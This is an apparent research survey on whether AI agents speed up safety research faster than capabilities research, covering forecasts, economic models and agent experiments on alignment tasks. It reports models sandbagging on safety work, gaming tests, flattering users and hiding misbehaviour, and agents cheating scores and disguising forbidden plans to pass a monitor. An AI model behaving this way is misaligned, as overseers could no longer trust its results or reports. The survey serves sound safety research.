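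These examples are suggestive, but logic and mathematics are closely related, and both have answers that a computer can check. Success there doesn't establish that training on moral philosophy would make a model better at designing a training run. Greenblatt and Stastny's worry about commercial training also depends on skills spreading poorly. If skills spread as freely as the critic suggests, commercial training should supply much of what the hardest safety work needs. The critic expects this, and thinks the missing skills will probably arrive by the time they matter most, either through scale or because companies train for them. If skills spread easily, then, deliberate work on conceptual reasoning helps capabilities more and is less necessary than if they spread poorly.

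The critic says they would change their mind if they saw examples of someone improving a narrow ability in a language model by a method with no more general mechanism that others could use elsewhere. This is a very high bar. The trained model must not get better at other tasks, and other people must not be able to apply the method to their own tasks. Almost any training recipe fails the second condition. A lab could train a model on safety researchers' judgements of alignment proposals and find that the model got no better at capabilities research, but another lab could still use the same recipe with judgements of training methods.

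But copying only matters if the method is new to the people copying it. AI companies already know how to train models on expert feedback, so a safety group that does the same mostly adds feedback about safety. Copying would matter for a new way of getting models to reason better. The critic warns that even vague details can let others reproduce a technique, and suggests that people doing such work invite others to look for risks in it and commit in advance to a policy for handling dangerous findings. The first kind of spread is easier to study, because researchers could train a model on conceptual safety questions and then test it on both safety and capabilities tasks it hadn't seen.

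*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (2026), by the LessWrong writer williawa, opposes the same plans but disagrees with the critic about the facts, holding that conceptual reasoning is almost independent of a model's overall capability. Williawa argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming. Strengthening it could lead models to develop coherent aims of their own earlier, while they are still less capable in other ways, and people could then safely get less work out of them on narrower tasks. The proposal williawa was answering acknowledged this risk and ranked it well above any effect on timelines, but its supporters expected better conceptual reasoning to help safety more than it helped scheming.

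If williawa is right about independence, improving conceptual reasoning could raise *s* without raising *c* much, as the plan's supporters want, but the plan could still be a mistake because the new ability could be a separate danger. If the critic is right, the ratio of the two is closer to 1, but the new ability is less of a separate danger. Each objection therefore partly weakens the other, and someone who wants to oppose the plan on both grounds has to say how much conceptual reasoning contributes to ordinary AI research.

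### Calendar time and trust

The critic then argues that any general speed-up leaves less time for projects that depend on calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method and developing ways to verify how others use computing power. Effective altruists used to talk about multiplying their impact, for instance by earning enough to pay ten charity workers instead of becoming one. The critic thinks speeding up AI does the reverse, because it makes every such project less likely to finish, as if the project had lost staff.

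*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a recent open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Some of those ways are technical, so research tools could help build them. But governments also have to agree on when to use them, and a faster coding agent does little to help them agree.

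How much this matters depends on the size of *c*. In the earlier example, conceptual reasoning raised *c* to 1.11, so a capability six years away would arrive about seven months sooner. With a *c* of 1.02, it would arrive only about six weeks sooner. The critic doesn't estimate the effect, so this step can't settle the matter.

Another reason the critic doubts that AI would help the campaigners is that AI companies will have the most computing power and perhaps better models than they release. If AI becomes good at lobbying, the companies will have the advantage, and they will probably not lobby for a pause.

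Before people hand conceptual alignment research to an AI, it has to be good at the work, and they need reason to believe it is being honest. Developers still can't reliably prevent flattery, dishonesty or departures from the principles they train models to follow. The critic expects models to become more skilled as they improve, and so thinks a lack of trustworthy models is more likely to delay the handover than a lack of skilled ones. Someone who wants the handover to go well could work on alignment directly, perhaps by studying the later stages of pretraining or by making models less able to recognise tests. The critic expects this to help at least as much, with less risk of advancing capabilities.

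Researchers disagree about how far away trustworthy models are. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed pretty well aligned, but remained very worried about future ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes people who have become more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job, seeing "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%. If the optimists are right, skill could take longer to achieve than trustworthiness.

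Research tasks provide more direct evidence for the critic. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that OpenAI caught its model GPT-6 Astra sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could, on safety research. A model that sandbags on safety tasks but performs as well as it can elsewhere lowers *s* without changing *c*, however skilled it is.

The trust argument doesn't apply to every use of the tools. Many research tasks have a score that anyone can compute, and frmsaul argues that people can delegate such tasks even to an AI they don't trust. Examples include auditing games, in which an agent must find a flaw that researchers have planted in a model, and making a model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. People still have to decide which scores are worth raising and whether a method that works now will work on smarter models. Lack of trust limits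 the use of AI more for these decisions, because a plausible but dishonest answer is harder to catch.

Trust is also difficult to separate from skill. People need good measures of alignment to know whether a model is trustworthy, and inventing those measures is conceptual research. Better conceptual reasoning could therefore help provide the trust that the critic wants first, but someone would have to judge any measures that an untrusted model proposed. The critic's preferred alternative, training models not to cheat on their tasks, has a milder version of the original problem. It would make models safer, but it would also make them more convenient assistants for capabilities research, as the critic acknowledges.

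### Whether the extra help is too small to matter

Some people accept that safety work helps capabilities but consider the help negligible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has written that incidental capabilities progress from safety research should be a small part of total progress. frmsaul makes the same argument for a proposed benchmark that would cover many kinds of safety research. frmsaul hopes the benchmark would lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compete to build the best safety research assistant, as they now compete on tests of AI development. Some of the skills involved, such as training small models, are also useful to capabilities teams. But frmsaul argues that so much talent and money already go into capabilities research that the additional effect is probably small compared with the benefits.

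*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes and rejects Christiano's argument, on the grounds that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, when well-informed people work to make them so. A well-funded field can therefore miss useful ideas, and an outsider may find one more than a few weeks before the field would have.

The critic of differential acceleration sees a tension in this reply. Supporters often say that improving conceptual reasoning is quite feasible because companies neglect it, but when someone raises the effect on capabilities, they say that companies have already found all the easy improvements. The critic finds it hard to believe both claims if the work overlaps with capabilities research, because it would then be an easy way to advance capabilities that companies had missed. The critic adds that openly available models may be easier to improve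 than the best private ones, and may also be dangerous.

This answer works against anyone who holds all of those beliefs about the same piece of work. But someone can defend the reply without them, because a useful contribution can matter a lot to a small field and very little to a large one. Suppose a finding saves 30 person-years of work in each field. That is 5% of a year's work for a safety field of 600 people, but only 0.5% for a capabilities field of 6,000. So a finding could be easy to make and useful to both fields, and still have only a small effect on capabilities.

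If a better model makes every researcher 5% faster, it speeds up both fields by 5%, however many people each employs. The size of capabilities research therefore doesn't limit a tool's effect on it, as it would with a finding. frmsaul's benchmark could act like a finding or a tool, depending on whether it mostly produces data about particular safety tasks or leads to models that are better at research generally.

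The remaining defence of building such tools is that companies would soon have built them anyway. If a company would have released an equally good tool six months later, releasing it now makes capabilities research 5% faster for six months, which saves about nine days. But this reasoning also shrinks the benefit to safety researchers, who would have had the company's tool six months later too. The defence works only if companies would have produced the part that helps capabilities and neglected the part that helps safety. They might plausibly neglect training data about auditing or tests of conceptual alignment work, which have few paying customers, but they are much less likely to neglect a general improvement in reasoning.

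So the critic's answer refutes the reply that the help is negligible for broad improvements, but does little to refute it for narrow ones. The critic claims only that the bet is unnecessarily risky when other work looks equally promising, and isn't confident that it would do more harm than good.

### Which kinds of alignment work to automate

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, written for Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) thinks that whether AI tools speed up safety research more than capabilities research depends on the kind of alignment work. Empirical work, the science of alignment, means designing and running experiments once people know what they are aiming for. Conceptual research works out what the aim should be, how to reach it and how to measure progress. Direct work, the engineering of alignment, makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by checking its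 training data or watching its behaviour during training.

Cotton-Barratt largely agrees with the critic about empirical research. An AI needs almost the same abilities to test which training method raises an alignment score as to test which one raises a coding score. Companies are already building agents with those abilities to develop more capable AI, so speeding up that work for the sake of alignment isn't a priority.

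Designing tests, including choosing the score, is often the hardest part of today's empirical research, but Cotton-Barratt classes it as conceptual because companies could automate everything else without it. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there are few reliable ways to tell whether it has made progress. Automating it could also contribute to dangerous technologies, but Cotton-Barratt thinks speeding it up would probably be good, partly because it would help with other large questions about how to handle advanced AI. An AI that did conceptual alignment research well could also prepare the other kinds of alignment work and judge how far to trust them, which would come close to solving the whole problem. People could start by collecting training data, building software that helps models produce better conceptual work, or designing benchmarks.

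That judgement rests on the view that the benefits to safety are large enough to accept some risk of both skills spreading and scheming, so it doesn't resolve the critic's worry about the first or williawa's about the second. The benchmarks also create a problem, because once there is a score, automated capabilities researchers can work on raising it. This could improve conceptual reasoning with little effort if the score measures the right thing, but deciding whether it does takes the kind of judgement that people are hoping to automate.

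Direct work has a related weakness. Cotton-Barratt thinks developers could become better at training aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. Developers might then get worse results by choosing the training method that scores highest than by following their best understanding of what works. A developer might even make one model safe without being able to tell whether the same methods will work on the next.

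If agents automate empirical research first, they will be able to raise alignment scores quickly while people are still unsure which scores are worth raising. Cotton-Barratt thinks this makes it more urgent to specify better measures now, so that the agents have worthwhile targets.

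## The case that capabilities research gains first

### Why work is easier to automate when people can check it

People who expect capabilities research to gain first start from the fact that tasks with a score are easy to automate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that developers who can tell good work from bad can train a model directly on that judgement. Even without such training, they can change the model's instructions or software, see whether its work improves, and try again. Developers who can't tell good work from bad may get work that flatters the reviewer or games the test, or work they can't make sense of.

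Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people check it. Number-go-up tasks have a score that anyone can compute, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. Normal empirical science has no single score, since a biologist must judge whether an experiment was well designed, what the results mean and what to try next. But later experiments expose many wrong answers, and other people can check the steps of a mathematical argument. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people have only arguments to rely on, and disagreements last much longer than in the sciences.

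Alignment researchers have number-go-up tasks of their own, such as reducing how often a model cheats on tests. Carlsmith considers much of their other work normal science, about as hard to check as work in biology or physics. Capabilities researchers also have to interpret results and choose between experiments. But they have an unusual number of good scores to measure progress with, while alignment includes more work that people can check only by argument, such as describing how a system might come to deceive its developers. Some of that work becomes empirical over time. Ideas about deceptive models were mostly theoretical until there were models capable enough to test them on.

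Even where alignment research has scores, they are less informative than capabilities scores, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains. A capabilities team trains a model, runs a benchmark and adjusts the training, and the benchmark usually measures something close to what the team wants. A safety team wants to know whether a model would do serious harm if it could, but can't safely give it the chance, so it has to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internals and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what those results imply about the real danger, and experts may reasonably disagree. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that safety may be harder to speed up because models may hide their misbehaviour, in which case a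 better score could mean only that they hide it better.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect the errors in AI-written safety research to be harder to find than human errors. Training a model on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Some of those would be mistakes no person would make, such as saving a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see it. Several results may also share one mistaken assumption, so that ten reassuring experiments provide little more evidence than one. A company that wrongly declares a model safe may learn of the mistake only after releasing it. If this is right, agents could produce much more safety research without a matching increase in reliable results, and counting experiments would overstate *s*.

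### Demski's warning in 2024

When Demski published *LLMs for Alignment Research* in April 2024, language models already seemed to be helping capabilities research more than safety research. Demski compared the situation to a short story by Gabriel Mukobi in which language models speed up capabilities research but speed up safety research much less. Demski was puzzled that the models helped with programming but not with safety research, because both tasks can start with a description in ordinary language. Programmers turn such descriptions into code, and researchers doing Demski's kind of safety research turn them into axioms.

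Demski thought mathematical philosophy might be harder than code, and that the models might have seen less of it in training. The models also tended to agree with whatever Demski wrote and repeat it back. But Demski recognised that language models help beginners more than experts, so someone who is a better safety researcher than programmer would find them more useful for programming even if the models were equally good at both. A reader added that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning, where the models did help. The essay describes one expert's experience with Claude 2 and GPT-4, and is useful mainly as early evidence that the tools helped with code first.

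### Carlsmith's grounds for hope

Carlsmith does not conclude that alignment must fall behind, partly because difficulty checking AI work also slows capabilities research. Models game coding tests, and coding is central to capabilities work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. A model asked for a plan to build more powerful AI might likewise flatter its user by endorsing a mistaken theory. AI companies will want to solve these problems, as will anyone hoping to automate drug discovery or business strategy. Their solutions should help alignment researchers too.

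Carlsmith gives two reasons why this may be only partly reassuring. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment. And if AI automates capabilities research before the rest of science, methods developed for biology may come when little time remains for alignment.

The other reason for hope is that agents able to do empirical alignment research could help automate conceptual alignment research. They could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check AI work, such as splitting a hard judgement into easier ones or having two AIs argue opposite sides. They could also study how models behave when nobody can check their answers, and improve the interpretability methods that show whether a model is being honest. People would then have better grounds for deciding how far to trust an AI's conceptual work. These experiments are harder to run on philosophical questions, because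 researchers don't have the right answers to compare against. The experiments might also show that the checking methods are of limited use, and a scheming model could distort the results.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher as good as top human experts, mainly by doing much more of the empirical work they already do. But these arguments are about whether automated alignment research can succeed, and capabilities research could still gain first even if it does. If AI has to automate experimental work before conceptual work, capabilities research will speed up before conceptual safety research does. Carlsmith therefore considers it extremely important that developers be able to hold back capabilities, and also expects alignment to need a lot of money, staff and computing power.

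### Wehner's forecast

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner tried to forecast whether AI will speed up alignment or capabilities research first, and used two scenarios to illustrate why the order matters. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but doesn't do much for alignment research until 2032. By then, capabilities researchers have made as much progress as they would have made in 20 years at the old pace. In the other, safety research speeds up in 2030 and capabilities research follows in 2032.

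Wehner rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research to judge which ones AI would speed up tenfold first, without trying to predict dates. The safety areas include tests for dangerous capabilities and AI control, keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to. The capabilities areas include agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, and post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text.

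Each area received a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning easier to speed up:

- how short its separate tasks are;
- how far it depends on routine engineering instead of insight;
- how much material an AI could learn from;
- how clearly researchers can tell success from failure;
- how little computing power limits its progress;
- how little a scheming AI could damage it;
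- how much AI companies want to automate it.

Wehner scored each area after skimming papers and reading AI-written reports on its daily work. Wehner counted papers on Google Scholar to measure the available material, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area to measure the need for insight. Wehner then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings and averaged these with the original scores, giving the models three-eighths of the weight. Each area's final score is a weighted average over the seven factors.

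| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Training and inference efficiency | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Post-training | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pretraining algorithms | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

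By these scores, capabilities research gains first overall, but not in every area. Improving the algorithms for pretraining, a model's initial training on text, scores below three of the safety areas because it needs so much computing power. Alignment theory scores lowest because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to judge.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and calls it very uncertain. It leaves out how well people can divide the work, and that researchers may move to other areas as AI takes over their own. A reader also pointed out that it assumes capabilities research needs relatively little taste or creativity. That may be true of improving current language models, but it was less true of the work that led to them, such as inventing the transformer, the network design they use. Wehner agreed that the forecast would matter much less if the next major advance came from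 a different kind of AI.

Another reader, Ben West, suggested adding a factor for work in which quantity matters more than quality. Control researchers, for instance, can learn from many examples of an AI planting a flaw in code, even if the flaws would fool only an amateur. Many mediocre ideas about pretraining are probably much less useful. Wehner agreed that this factor favours AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as data generation in capabilities research, but did not think it changed the conclusion.

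### How much depends on the weights

The table below breaks the forecast down by factor. The field averages and everything derived from them are recalculated from Wehner's published scores and are not part of the forecast. The last column shows how much each factor contributes to the capabilities lead of 1.24 points, and a minus sign means the factor favours safety.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the lead |
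|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | 0.01 |
| Insight or engineering | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | 0.38 |
| Data availability | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | 0.08 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | 1.18 |
| Compute or labour | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Scheming risk | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | 0.34 |
| Company incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | 0.30 |

Feedback quality and computing power have the largest weights and almost cancel out. Removing feedback quality alone shrinks the capabilities lead from 1.24 to about 0.08, far too little to support a forecast made this way. Removing scheming risk alone leaves capabilities ahead by about 0.94. Removing both puts safety ahead by about 0.43.

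With the other weights fixed, the order reverses once the weight on computing power rises from 2.5 in the forecast to above about 5.4, or from 29% of the total weight to about 47%. Someone who thinks computing power is the main limit on AI progress might well give it that much. The forecast therefore depends less on the exact scores than on whether poor feedback holds back safety research more than a shortage of chips holds back capabilities research.

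A lead of 1.24 points also can't be converted into months or a speed-up ratio, because the scale measures only how suitable an area seems for automation. The averages count every area equally, however many people work in it and however much it contributes to making AI safe. Leaving out alignment theory, for example, raises the safety average to 5.50. Omitting it would make sense if safety doesn't need much new theory, but would hide the main problem if it does.

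Wehner also sees the most room for improvement in feedback quality. Safety researchers could build models with known flaws for agents to find, or simulate contests between an AI that tries to cause harm and the people guarding against it. They could also publish their failed experiments for AIs to learn from. This would turn more safety work into tasks where agents try to raise a score, but it would help only to the extent that the new scores measure real safety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its results cover only failures that benchmarks or auditing tools can measure.

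### Computing power or labour

A capabilities researcher with an idea for pretraining may have to wait for a training run, and a tool that writes the code instantly doesn't make the chips any faster. Suppose capabilities projects spend half their time waiting for computers and safety projects spend a tenth. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast in both fields, *c* is about 1.8 and *s* about 5.3, so the speed-up ratio is about 2.9. Now suppose AI makes the rest of safety research only twice as fast, because so much of it is hard to check. Then *s* is also about 1.8, and the ratio falls to 1. In this example, worse feedback exactly cancels the advantage safety research gets from needing fewer chips.

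The shares are invented, and safety's advantage may not last. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary pretraining produced scheming models, safety researchers would have to try other kinds of pretraining, and their experiments could quickly become expensive. Waiting time also overstates how much the supply of chips limits research if extra labour can make better use of them. A team of AI researchers could choose its experiments more carefully, or learn from small runs what would otherwise take large ones.

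The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If it is 0, computing power and labour work only in a fixed proportion, so adding labour without adding chips achieves nothing. If it is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough that a fixed supply of chips doesn't cap research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the wages, chip prices, staff numbers and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

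Two economic models gave opposite estimates of how easily companies can substitute computing power and researchers for each other. The first measures computing power in ordinary units. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, companies bought far more computing power per employee, and the estimate was 2.58, meaning that companies can easily replace one with the other. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. These experiments became more expensive as the AI models grew, and the estimate was about 0, meaning that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

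Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is right, and they had only 27 observations. They also assumed that every company's research computing power was always a third of what it used to train models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research. Whitfill and Wu's estimates would be the same for any steady ratio of research to training computing power, but they could be badly wrong if that ratio changed a lot over the decade.

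Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating with no additional people or chips if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do, made AI research at least 15% more productive. The productivity gain per point has averaged around 9% since coding agents launched, but they report that it has been rising, so it may be higher than that by late 2026. Even below this threshold, *c* can be well above 1. A tool that doubles the pace of research once would still bring dangerous capabilities forward, even if progress didn't keep accelerating afterward.

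The same economists expect AI to help most with the parts of capabilities research that are easy to check, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less with new model designs. Those easier gains could run out. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, agents can at most double its efficiency. Capabilities progress could therefore speed up early and then slow down, unless agents also become good at the parts that are harder to check.

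Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does per unit of computing power. Many copies of a weak model, like many first-year students, can't replace a leading researcher, and a company whose model can do almost every task still needs enough chips to run it. A self-sustaining acceleration requires fast progress on both, and it occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli does not treat this as a probability, because the simulations only cover the range of published estimates. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, so a shortage of AI labour was more often the obstacle than a shortage of tasks AI could do. The simulations leave out the computing power that experiments need, so they can't settle the question that divided Whitfill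 and Wu's estimates.

In the baseline of Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of a field's tasks, even unlimited AI labour makes the field only about 6 times as fast, because people still have to do the rest. If AI can do three-quarters, the ceiling is about 35 times. If those shares described safety and capabilities research respectively, the difference would matter little while AI labour was scarce but could become very large once it was abundant. A shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the difference by holding back capabilities research before it came near its ceiling.

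AI labour also runs on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Safety teams need chips for their agents too, even when their experiments are small. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint in AI development, assumes that a company working at full speed gives half its computing power to capabilities research and 5% to safety. On that assumption, the company could double safety's share by moving a tenth of capabilities research's computing power to safety.

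### Longer tests for more capable models

Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, disputed the forecast in the comments beneath it. He thought AI's difficulty with long tasks would become a much bigger problem for capabilities research than for alignment. Capabilities researchers usually need to measure what a model can do. Once a model handles most week-long tasks, the obvious test is to give it harder ones and wait, which takes a very long time. AIs might then do well on tasks lasting hours but fail at tasks lasting months, just when capabilities research needed them to do the longer tasks. Researchers would have to speed up the tests or find a quicker substitute.

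Shah made two exceptions. Researchers who make a model cheaper to train or run leave its abilities unchanged, so they don't need to keep measuring them. Those who work on pretraining can use how well the model predicts text as a good, quick measure. The delay in measuring abilities therefore mainly affects post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding. It may also be shorter than it seems, because an AI can finish some tasks much faster than a person.

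Another reader asked whether safety research only looked quicker because it was younger and still had easy discoveries to make. Shah was making a stronger claim. The natural test of alignment would be to let an AI gain enough power to take over and see whether it did. Nobody can run that test, so safety researchers have always had to use substitutes, many of which are quick to run.

Wehner was open to the point about long tasks but asked for more detail, and replied that feedback quality was the main reason to expect capabilities research to gain first. Shah agreed that the argument was really about feedback. By Wehner's scores, if feedback in the three affected areas became as poor as the safety average, the capabilities lead would roughly halve, from 1.24 to about 0.62, but would not reverse.

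Agents can run short safety tests quickly and often, but people still have to judge whether a model that behaves well for an hour would behave well once it had real power. A month-long test of a model's ability to run a software project is slow, but at the end the researchers know whether the project worked. Longer tests would slow capabilities research without making safety research easier to trust, so they would raise the speed-up ratio only by lowering *c*.

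### Where the positions part

The three positions differ on which research work agents can do, who uses the tools, and how much each field's work helps the other. If agents can do safety work that has no obvious score, the main reason to expect capabilities research to gain first is much weaker. But such agents speed up safety research only if safety researchers use them, and those researchers may get less computing power or later access to the best models. Chan and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI helps safety teams more or less than other teams. If tools and findings made for safety also help capabilities researchers a lot, safety research could speed up considerably, but no more than capabilities research does.

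## What AI agents have achieved in each kind of research

Anthropic researchers have twice given Claude agents an alignment problem and left them to work on it for days. Both times, a program scored each attempt, so the agents could tell how well they were doing. Most tests of agents on capabilities research are set up the same way, so the two fields can be roughly compared.

### Training a strong model under a weak teacher

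If AI systems become smarter than people, people will need a way to train systems whose work they can't judge well. The first experiment, by Wen and colleagues in spring 2026, studied this problem with two language models. A small one, with about half a billion parameters, stood in for the human supervisor, and one about eight times as large stood in for the smarter system. The small model labelled examples, for instance by picking the better of two chatbot replies, and got many of them wrong. The agents had to use those labels to train the larger model to do nearly as well as it would have with correct ones.

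The score is called performance gap recovered:

(accuracy reached − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the small teacher is right 60% of the time and the large student would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the student to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. A method that leaves the student no better than its teacher scores 0.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for judging chat replies, and the best scored 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour.

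Each agent had its own workspace and posted its findings to a shared forum. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague direction to explore, because agents without one soon converged on a few approaches. The agents did worse with more detailed guidance. Those with a fixed workflow went straight to full training runs, while those without one first ran a small experiment to check whether an idea's premise was true.

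The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 exaggerates the agents' advantage over people. The two researchers only tuned others' published methods, and they had much less working time. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and see the test score each time, so some of their improvement may have come from choosing whatever happened to suit that test.

Wen and colleagues checked this by applying two of the agents' methods to new problems, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on predictions the large model made before training, which were much weaker for code.

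Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The method estimates the probability that each of the teacher's labels is right, and the strong model then trains on those probabilities. To get the estimates, they ask the strong model which reply it prefers, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and combine its answers with an estimate of how often the teacher errs on similar examples. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it added half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that the way they asked Sonnet for its preferences was too crude, and they had not tried better ways. The method may still work at that scale, but nobody had shown that it does.

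The agents also cheated, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, they found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could do well without the teacher. In coding, they wrote tests and ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

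The agents took over most of the work of coming up with ideas and testing them, but people had to design a test that resisted cheating and then check the results on fresh data. This division of work affects what the experiment implies for *s*. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

### Reducing ten alignment failures

The second experiment, from August 2026, had better defences against cheating. Chen and colleagues assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten alignment failures. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent used it to train a small model for about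 half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

The program scored each method on each benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. It combined the scores from the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The program also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

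| Alignment failure | Distance closed by the best method | Relative size of the larger model in the transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a goal's measure) | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
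| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 2 times |

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on the larger models. In audits with Petri, the trained models were safer in almost every comparison. These results are stronger evidence of real improvement than the first experiment produced.

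The comparison with people is weaker because the people couldn't test their ideas and revise them. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities. An agent in that position would have seen the result and tried something else.

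The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. An agent's model use costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid the researchers.

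They also tested whether agents benefit from starting with a person's idea, and thirty runs with one did about as well as thirty without. But all the agents had read the same survey of published research, so this doesn't show that they didn't need human insight. In a single test on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the share of the distance closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

In another part of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri audits. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of it. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 examples, but it was working directly to improve the audit score and had only ten failures to deal with, while ordinary alignment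 training has to cover much more.

Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun, ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. The low rate is encouraging, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might do more damage.

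Another version of the paper has a title that limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, and Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when models work as agents for days. Experiments would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities. Shah predicted that long tests would mainly slow capabilities research, but if Chen and colleagues are right, safety research will also lose much of its speed advantage.

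### Agents that build AI systems

Agents have had comparable success in capabilities research. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal et al., 2026) tests agents on six tasks from AI development. In the pretraining task, an agent has twelve hours and four chips to train a language model from scratch. It chooses the model's design and size, and its score depends on how well the model predicts text the agent hasn't seen. A larger model can learn more from each passage but gets through less text in twelve hours, so an agent that writes faster training code can train a larger model on the same amount of text. The other tasks include training a coding agent and building the software that runs a finished model for users.

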